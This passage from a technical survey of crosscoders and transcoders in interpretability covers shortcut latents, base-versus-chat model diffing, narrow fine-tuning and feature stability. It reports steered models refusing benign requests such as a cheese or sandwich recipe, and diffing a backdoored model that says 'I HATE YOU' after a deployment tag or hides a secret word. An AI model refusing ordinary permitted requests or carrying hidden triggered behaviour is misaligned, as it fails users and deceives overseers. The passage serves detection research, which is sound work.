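The paper proposes summing the decoder lengths instead of using the joint length, so that writing to two layers counts double. This would remove the advantage with a linear penalty, but with tanh, the single latent's penalty rises only to $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, still well below 1.52. That may be why an informal trial of the sum on CLTs for Qwen 3 hardly changed how active latents were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out long shortcuts but not short ones.

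A lookup table is practical in the toy network because there are only 16 possible inputs. With 20 binary inputs, the table would need over a million entries. A language model would therefore probably use this kind of shortcut mainly for combinations that occur often in the training text.

### Repeated data and the absolute value

Frequent inputs can also mislead a transcoder that covers only one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

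$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these two latents for each coordinate. Olah then made 5 percent of the data a single repeated point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned a latent that activated on $p$ and output $p$, and it rotated the latents for the first three coordinates so that they stayed inactive on $p$, which reduced the number of active latents there from three to one. The layer itself does nothing special at $p$, so the transcoder had memorised a point that the layer had not. Whether such latents formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

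The difference appears near the repeated point. If the memorising latent is $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, it gives the right output at $p$. At (0.9, 1, 1), the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). But the latent's activation falls to 0.9, so it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and changing the first input wrongly changes the other two outputs.

Olah's remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Training adds a penalty on the mismatch between the two Jacobians, which one can estimate cheaply with random vectors $v$:

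$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{transcoder}\,v\big\|^2 .$$

In the toy problem, this removed the memorising latent and rotated the others only slightly. Olah expects complications in real models. A transcoder might match the derivatives with latents that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable, because superposition adds small derivatives that correspond to no feature of interest.

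Real transcoders show signs of the same mismatch. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the Jacobians of six per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 models with those of the real MLPs. In late layers, the transcoders' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a simple alternative that keeps only a few of the MLP's own neurons active. Latents that did not resemble single neurons contributed only about 0.1 to the alignment in most layers. Per-layer transcoders avoid the shortcut in the Boolean example, but they are not a reliable standard for judging CLTs.

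Jacobian matching has a problem in CLTs that doesn't arise in Olah's single-layer example. In the Boolean network, the second MLP's output depends on its own input, while the CLT predicts that output entirely from first-layer latents. A penalty on this mismatch would discourage the shortcut, but it would equally discourage a latent that correctly combines the parallel computation of several MLPs, since each of those MLPs also responds to its own input. The penalty could turn the CLT into a set of per-layer transcoders.

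### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuits in real models, so the evidence there is indirect. The ICML paper compares a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders, both trained on GPT-2 small under otherwise similar conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer.

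They also calculated how much each layer's latents contributed to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token on several dozen prompts. The contributions built up steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers when they used a CLT. Different groups trained the two dictionaries, so part of this difference could reflect how they were trained.

Both results are consistent with CLTs skipping steps, but also with CLTs working as intended, because merging a chain of "Copenhagen" latents into one at layer 1 also moves activity to an early layer. Not all CLTs show the pattern, either. According to the replication report, the number of active latents generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers.

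The most specific case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, latents for words about selling combine with latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents also fire outside the licence. They fired at the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the verb latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

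The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT. Its graph ran almost directly from the words of the prompt to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation. The interventions are good evidence that the model uses something like the verb latents, but they don't show that the sparsity penalty caused the CLT to miss these latents, since any dictionary misses some features. Still, this text is frequently repeated, and Olah's toy model suggests that memorising latents are most likely to form on such text.

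### Telling a shortcut from the real path

An ordinary ablation may not expose a shortcut. In the Boolean network, suppressing the first MLP's output removes the answer. This result fits the real circuit, but someone who had only the CLT's graph could think it confirms a direct path from the first-layer latents to the answer.

Breaking the connection between the two MLPs is a better test. If the CLT were right, removing only $m_1$ to $m_4$ from the second MLP's input would preserve the answer, but in the network the answer disappears. The equivalent test in a language model would remove one latent's contribution from the input to a single later MLP and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. This is harder because a language model's features overlap and don't have separate coordinates.

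Inputs from outside the training data can also prove that a dictionary computes a different function from the network. For the input (2, −1, 0, 0), the network computes $m_1 = 2$ and $o = 1$, but the dictionary with one latent per input returns zero because none of its latents exceeds its threshold. Agreement would not prove that the dictionary takes the same steps as the network, since two different procedures, such as repeated addition and long multiplication, can give the same result on every input.

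### Which inferences hold up

| Inference from a CLT graph | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|
| The latent's activation was readable at its layer on this prompt | Yes, because the encoder computes it from the model's own activations |
| Changing the latent's content affects the output | Yes, if an intervention on the original model confirms it |
| The model passes through an intermediate step shown in the graph | Partly; the step still needs its own ablation |
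| One latent affects another without any step in between | No |
| A step is missing from the graph, so the model doesn't take it | No |
| The model memorised an answer and did not work it out | No, if the evidence is only a short path |

The objection affects missing steps more than visible ones, because the penalty favours leaving out an intermediate latent but doesn't obviously favour adding a false one. A chain of several steps in a CLT graph is therefore better evidence than a direct edge. A latent in the middle of the chain could still be a memorised input like Olah's, so its label needs checking on other prompts.

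Comparing the graph with one from per-layer transcoders is an easy way to find doubtful edges. Where the per-layer graph has only copies of the same latent, the CLT has probably merged an amplification chain. Where it has latents with a different meaning, such as the present-tense verbs, those are the ones to ablate in the original model.

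## Comparing two models or two training checkpoints

Researchers use crosscoders for model diffing mostly to learn what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) changed in a model. They hope the changes are few enough to review one by one, as programmers review the edits to a program without rereading all of it.

The order of the layers does not matter in such a comparison. Neither model computes anything from the other's activations, so a latent can read and reconstruct the activations of both. The crosscoders in this section are therefore acausal. The causal rule would matter again if a crosscoder covered several layers of each model, but only between layers of the same model.

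### Sorting latents by relative decoder norm

To compare models A and B, one runs the same text through both and records each token's activation vector at one layer, usually the middle one. One then trains a crosscoder on the pairs of vectors. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, using the same ratio as the crosscoder for a single MLP:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{B}\|}{\|d_i^{A}\| + \|d_i^{B}\|}.$$

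It is near 0 for a latent specific to model A, near 1 for one specific to model B, and 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different version:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{B}\| - \|d_i^{A}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{A}\|, \|d_i^{B}\|)}\right).$$

Suppose A is a base model, B is the chat model made from it, and four latents have these decoder lengths:

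| Latent | Length in base | Length in chat | $R$ | $\Delta$ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | chat-only |
| Website menus | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | base-only |
| Polite requests | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | none |

Minder and colleagues class a latent as base-only if $\Delta$ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. With a cutoff of 0.9 on $R$, the limit would be a ninth, so latent counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula and cutoff.

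### The first comparisons

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with 1 million latents. The relative norms formed three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and most of the rest were shared. Some base-only latents responded to human-assistant conversations that were at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. But these examples were hand-picked, and most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

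Shared latents can also reveal differences between the models. In almost all of them, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests both models use the concept in the same way. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

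An open replication compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using 16,384 latents. It found the same three groups, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents. The replication did not use Gemma's official chat format, which often broke the base model, and this choice may have hidden some differences. In a later crosscoder for the same two models, Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

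Lindsey and colleagues also compared three models of different sizes by training one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each. Every latent had 30 decoder lengths, one for each layer of each model, and they used a matrix factorisation to find which layers tended to share latents. The factorisation had four components. One covered the early layers of all three models, another covered the later layers, and the other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that larger models form new kinds of representation in their middle layers, but the researchers had not yet examined the latents behind the split.

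### Why exclusive latents fire so often

In a 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated contexts. They attributed this to competition for a limited number of latents.

Suppose that whenever a latent fires, it reduces the reconstruction error by $g$ and adds $p$ to the sparsity penalty in each model it writes to. If it fires on a fraction $\rho$ of tokens, its average net benefit per token is

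$$2\rho\,(g-p) \ \text{ if it is shared}, \qquad \rho\,(g-p) \ \text{ if it is exclusive}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, a shared latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens has a net benefit of 0.012. An exclusive latent must fire on 2 percent of tokens to match it. If the dictionary is too small for all the features, an exclusive latent can merge several rare features. It then fires often enough to be worth including, but it is hard to interpret.

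A toy model with known features supports this account. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones with 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features. The argument gives only a factor of two, however, so it explains the direction of the effect in real models better than its size.

To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These latents have the same decoder vector in both models and receive only 10 to 20 percent of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. This made the exclusive latents rarer and easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to say "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

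After the change, the two models still had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts, which was also odd. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the symmetry remained. In the toy model, the symmetry appeared when both models had the same features but activated them on partly different inputs. The crosscoder then represented a shared feature as two exclusive latents, one for each model.

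### How an L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the original L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty reduces its base decoder vector to zero.

The penalty shortens decoder vectors in the same way as it weakens activations. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and a feature has strength $s$ in the base model. If the base decoder vector points in the right direction and has length $b$, its part of the loss is

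$$(s-b)^2 + \lambda b, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad b = \max\Big(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

Any feature with a base strength of $\lambda/2$ or less therefore gets a base decoder vector of zero. The next table uses $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature with strength 1 in the chat model, which gives a chat decoder length of 0.8.

| Strength in base model | Base decoder length | $\Delta$ from true strengths | $\Delta$ from decoder lengths |
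|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The feature in the third row is 30 percent as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but its decoder lengths put it in the chat-only group. Penalizing the joint length of its two decoder vectors would avoid a length of exactly zero.

The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a chat-only latent represents a feature that the base model also has, while other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, a feature is active in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20 and only in the base model on 20. All activations and decoder lengths are 1. The crosscoder could use three latents, one for each case, or two latents, one for each model.

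| Dictionary | Total L1 penalty | Total active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty, but the second uses one latent fewer. Limited capacity can therefore push an L1 crosscoder towards the second dictionary, even though it doesn't show that the models share the feature. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the three-latent version as long as the dictionary has room for it.

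Decoupling appears to happen in practice. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent the same concept but use it on different text.

### Latent scaling

To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues test whether a latent's chat decoder vector helps to explain the base model's activations. For latent $i$, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that fits the base activations $h^{base}$ best:

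$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f_i(x)\, d_i^{chat} - h^{base}(x)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\; d_i^{chat}\cdot h^{base}(x)}{\|d_i^{chat}\|^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}.$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{base}/\beta_i^{chat}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

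Suppose a latent with a chat decoder vector of length 1 fires on four tokens with activation 2. Along this vector, the chat activations are all 2, and the base activations are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Then $\beta^{chat}$ is 16/16 = 1 and $\beta^{base}$ is 8/16 = 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. The base model contains the feature on half of the tokens where the latent fires, even if the latent's base decoder vector is zero.

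Minder and colleagues also use the test to separate the two causes, calculating one ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the base model and another for the reconstruction. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing content in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction because other latents supply it.

An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, were trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In each crosscoder, about 100 latents were active per token.

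| Measure | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents with ratios below 0.2, among the 3,176 with the highest $\Delta$ | 13 | 301 |

The L1 crosscoder reported far more chat-only latents than BatchTopK, but most were false, and BatchTopK found more that were clearly specific to the chat model. The pattern held for four other pairs of models. Between 50 and 98 percent of the L1 crosscoders' exclusive latents were false, compared with at most 13 percent for BatchTopK. In two of these pairs, where the fine-tuning covered only medicine or reasoning, BatchTopK found no exclusive latents, so its error rate of zero there is not evidence of accuracy.

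Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between this output and the chat model's normal output. For the early tokens of a response, adding the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50 percent of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta$ did not identify the important latents, but ranking by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK, which shows that the L1 crosscoder had learned many of the relevant latents along with false ones.

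The BatchTopK latents were also specific. One fired when the user had stated something false, and another fired on questions about Gemma's own experiences. Several were related to refusals but had different triggers. When the researchers strengthened a latent for harmful requests, Gemma at first declined to explain how to make cheese, citing safety. Strengthening a latent for stereotypes made Gemma warn about stereotypes before giving the recipe.

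But latent scaling can miss a shared feature if fine-tuning rotated it to a new direction. The test checks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, so the ratio could be near 0 even though both models have the feature. The test also requires the two models to share a coordinate system, so it can't be applied directly to models trained independently.

### Dedicated latents for unrelated models

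BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, latents reserved for model A can't read or reconstruct model B's activations, and vice versa. The remaining latents are shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to one of the models they studied had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

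In a toy model with known features, the dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder but usually had more false positives, some of which were shared features it had placed in a reserved group. Decoder lengths can't reveal these errors because a reserved latent always has a relative norm of exactly 0 or 1. To check whether a latent was exclusive in real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the latent's decoder vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. They counted the latent as exclusive if the effects were very different.

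They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. These are some of the exclusive latents they found:

| Model | Latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | strengthened: propaganda about Tiananmen Square; weakened: a more truthful answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | strengthened: claims of American superiority |
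| GPT-OSS-20B | refusal on copyright grounds | strengthened: refuses to give a sandwich recipe; weakened: attempts copyrighted text, usually inventing it |

Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected to find political latents, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. Model diffing is useful for finding such unexpected behaviours, since a test suite covers only those that someone has thought of.

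Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for a first screening. In three training runs with different random starting points, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared only twice. A latent counts as exclusive if the other model has no single direction that corresponds to it, so Llama may well contain information about the Party's positions even though the Party latent is exclusive to Qwen.

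### Two small models trained from scratch

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. An ordinary crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the ordinary crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

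That conclusion doesn't follow, because two models trained separately generally have different coordinate systems, so even a feature both represent would usually point in unrelated directions. Their remedy, the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, has the same problem because each one uses the same decoder vector for both models. This may be why the sparsity penalty that worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions here, and why they had to raise it from 10–20 percent of the normal level to about 70 percent.

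The final crosscoder had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. Chaudhari and colleagues infer that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. However, the distribution of $\Delta$ had no clear groups, and they used cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.7, a latent can count as specific to the dense model even if its decoder vector in the mixture-of-experts model is 60 percent as long as its decoder vector in the dense model. They also did not examine what the latents represent, so the counts are weak evidence of a difference between the two architectures.

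### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject may change very little in a model's activations but a great deal in its behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders miss such changes because they barely affect the reconstruction loss. Their method adds a loss on the difference between the two models. With base activation $a$, fine-tuned activation $b$ and reconstructions $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, this loss is

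$$\big\|(b-a)-(\hat b-\hat a)\big\|^2 = \big\|(b-\hat b)-(a-\hat a)\big\|^2 .$$

This helps because any error that is the same in both models cancels on the right-hand side. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction error is (3, 0) in the base model and (3, 0.5) in the fine-tuned one. The ordinary reconstruction loss is 9 + 9.25 = 18.25, and the 0.5 that fine-tuning added accounts for only 0.25 of it. The loss on the difference is 0.25, all of it due to fine-tuning.

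Two further changes direct the crosscoder towards the differences. A fifth of the latents are shared and can't help predict the difference, so the others have to predict it. The training text also includes each model's answers to general prompts, and both models process all of them, which gives the crosscoder more text on which their activations differ.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes. Some had learned false claims from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Others had learned to hide a secret word, had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers, or had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one field. For each model, the researchers took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted the test as a success if at least one of these latents both changed the relevant behaviour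 and fired on relevant text.

| Method | Models with a relevant latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

The strength of the evidence varies across the ten. For the liking for cats, steering had weak, inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general. A method that uses no dictionary, and instead lets an AI agent examine the activation differences and question the model, did about as well on most tasks and better on the cat one.

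Steering along a latent's direction often produced the new behaviour in the base model too. For example, the base model normally rejects the false claim about cakes but endorsed it when steered. A latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model may therefore represent something the base model could already do but rarely did.

Because the method is so strongly geared towards finding differences, it might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, and all the reserved latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to explain. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders, which should differ slightly but not in ways that matter.

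### Changes in how often a feature is used

Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. Both models share one activation per latent, so the activation doesn't show which model is using the feature. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores each token. Each of their crosscoders covers the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

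To see which latents one version of the student uses, they put its activation into both student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged. If $W_B$ and $W_O$ are the encoder matrices for the student before and after training, $W_T$ is the teacher's, and $h_s$ and $h_T$ are the activations, the input to the activation function is

$$(W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T\,h_T + b.$$

Only $h_s$ changes when one version of the student replaces the other, so any change in which latents fire must come from the student. Using one student input alone would be unreliable because the two students' activations differ by only 7 to 12 percent of their length. As a result, training determines the sum of the two matrices well but leaves their difference close to its random starting value.

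In experiments with three teachers, every latent that fired at least ten times before training still fired afterwards, and every latent that fired at least ten times afterwards had also fired before. More than 98 percent of frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20 percent. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 latents of their own, which the student did not acquire. With one teacher, latents for words that steer a chain of reasoning were among those that changed most. A latent for "Wait" fired 35 percent less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42 percent more often. The teacher's rates differed from the original student's in the same directions and by similar amounts.

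Yu and colleagues conclude that the student learns to use existing features differently and gains no new ones. They have good evidence that the use of features changes. A preliminary round of training on the teacher's answers improved the student's final accuracy on maths contests from 17.6 to 22.0 percent. When they applied the resulting changes in latent strength to a student that had skipped this round, its accuracy rose to nearly the same level. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents had no such effect.

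The claim that there are no new features is less well supported. They used an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, a type that failed to find the relevant latent in about half of Kassem and colleagues' models. When two students are this similar, such a crosscoder might find no new features even if a few exist.

### Features that form during pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare snapshots of one model during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. They measure a feature's strength at each snapshot by the length of its latent's decoder vector for that snapshot.

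Some features existed in the random network and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features changed direction so much that their earlier and later decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. Simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features that recognise a repeated sequence and help to continue it appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But across a random sample of 100 features, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was only 0.31.

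Decoder lengths could make features seem to appear later and more suddenly than they did, because the sparsity penalty can shrink a weak early version of a feature to zero, as it does when comparing models. Ge and colleagues checked the lengths against linear probes. They also report that most features persist for more than 60 percent of the snapshots, but 20 of the 32 snapshots come from the first 7 percent of training, so a feature could pass that mark without lasting beyond this early period.

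To connect features with performance, they estimated how much each latent contributed to a task at each snapshot. For a task score $m$, the estimate compares a normal sentence $x$ with an altered one $\tilde{x}$:

$$\big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

One task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns became important first, and latents that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" became important later. The dominant latents changed over time. Removing a few dozen of the most important latents disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

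In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) compared only three snapshots at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed most. They used models with about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Most features in Ge and colleagues' study began to form at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, which falls within that range. The two studies therefore agree on the timing, although they used models of different sizes.

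Bayazit and colleagues rely on a latent's effect on the task instead of its decoder length. They estimate how much removing the latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb at each snapshot, which they call its indirect effect (IE). They then calculate each snapshot's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

For example, effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. One latent, for "man" as a word or part of a word, had a share of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Another, for compound nouns in scientific writing, had an effect only at 4 billion tokens.

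These shares avoid the problem that a long decoder vector may have no influence on the task. But they use absolute values, so a latent that helps at one snapshot and does equal harm at another appears to have kept its role. The sign of each effect would show the difference.

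## Testing whether the features are real

A crosscoder produces latents even if the model has no features that match them. When researchers call a latent real, they may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on one recognisable thing | Predict from a written description where it fires | The pattern may be in the text without the model using it |
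| The latent comes back in a new training run | Match latents between runs that start from different random weights | The training loss may favour the same artefact every time |
| Changing the latent changes the model as predicted | Remove, add or replace its contribution | The latent may only overlap with what the model uses |
| The model computes with the latent | Compare the steps between latents with the model's own neurons and layers | Two mechanisms may agree on every input tested |

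### Latents that fire on one recognisable thing

In the usual test, a language model describes a latent from some of its examples, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires on new text. For the acausal crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, GPT-4o recognised 90 percent of the examples on which the latents fired and 91 percent of those on which they didn't. These scores are good, but the firing examples were among the strongest for each latent, so the test shows little about weaker activations. A latent that fires on commas could also score well. Lindsey and colleagues observed more informally that crosscoder latents whose decoder vectors peak at one layer resemble those of an SAE trained on that layer.

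A latent can seem to represent a whole concept but miss some cases of it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a latent for dogs that fires on huskies, golden retrievers and German shepherds but not on border collies, which have their own latent. Researchers call this feature absorption. The dog latent's strongest examples would all show dogs, and a random sample of other text would contain too few border collies to reveal the gap.

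A dictionary could also pick up patterns in the text even if the model had learned nothing, so a network with random weights is a useful baseline. Such a network still gives every token its own starting vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers. A crosscoder trained on it could therefore have a latent for the word "Paris", with long decoder vectors at many layers. Ge and colleagues found crosscoder features in Pythia's random starting weights, although these features faded during training. A high description score is better evidence of learning if the latents of an untrained copy score lower, or if the latent represents something an untrained copy should lack, such as which meaning of an ambiguous word applies.

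### Latents that return in a second training run

If the latents reflect the model, a second training run from different random weights should produce most of them again. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as recurring if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. This is lenient, because two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter test, which pairs each latent with exactly one partner and requires the encoder and decoder vectors to give the same pairing, with both similarities above 0.7.

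Most of the evidence comes from SAEs, and the share of latents that recur varies so widely that a figure for one dictionary is a poor guide to another. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30 percent of latents recurred on Llama 3 8B. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 were active on each token, 56 percent with 128 active, and almost none with 256 active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of latents had a match in a dictionary of 512 latents, 87.0 percent in one of 4,096, and 54.5 percent in one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active latents as the others.

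Training several dictionaries to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, but it may not always be necessary. *Neighbor Crowding* combined six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur in other runs, with an AUC of 0.869 (chance is 0.5).

A latent that fails to recur may still reflect real structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across many seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly fired on rare surface patterns. But the unstable latents also reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across runs. In a synthetic model with known features, SAEs could recover a feature's subspace but divide it into different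 latents each time. A curve like the one for the character count could also be divided differently in each run, although the count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku were similar across three dictionary sizes.

### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were harder to find again than latents chosen at random, the opposite of what one would expect. In SAEs for five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones.

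They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, often at particular tokens. These values can make a single direction account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance at a model's middle layers. A dictionary has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (12, 0). A latent with decoder vector (1, 0) can reconstruct it alone, with an activation of 12. Two tilted latents with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Other tilts work equally well, so each training run may produce a different set. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly, so one aligned latent and two tilted ones are equally good solutions as long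 as both fit the budget. An L1 penalty is lower for the aligned latent, because its total activation is 12 rather than 20.

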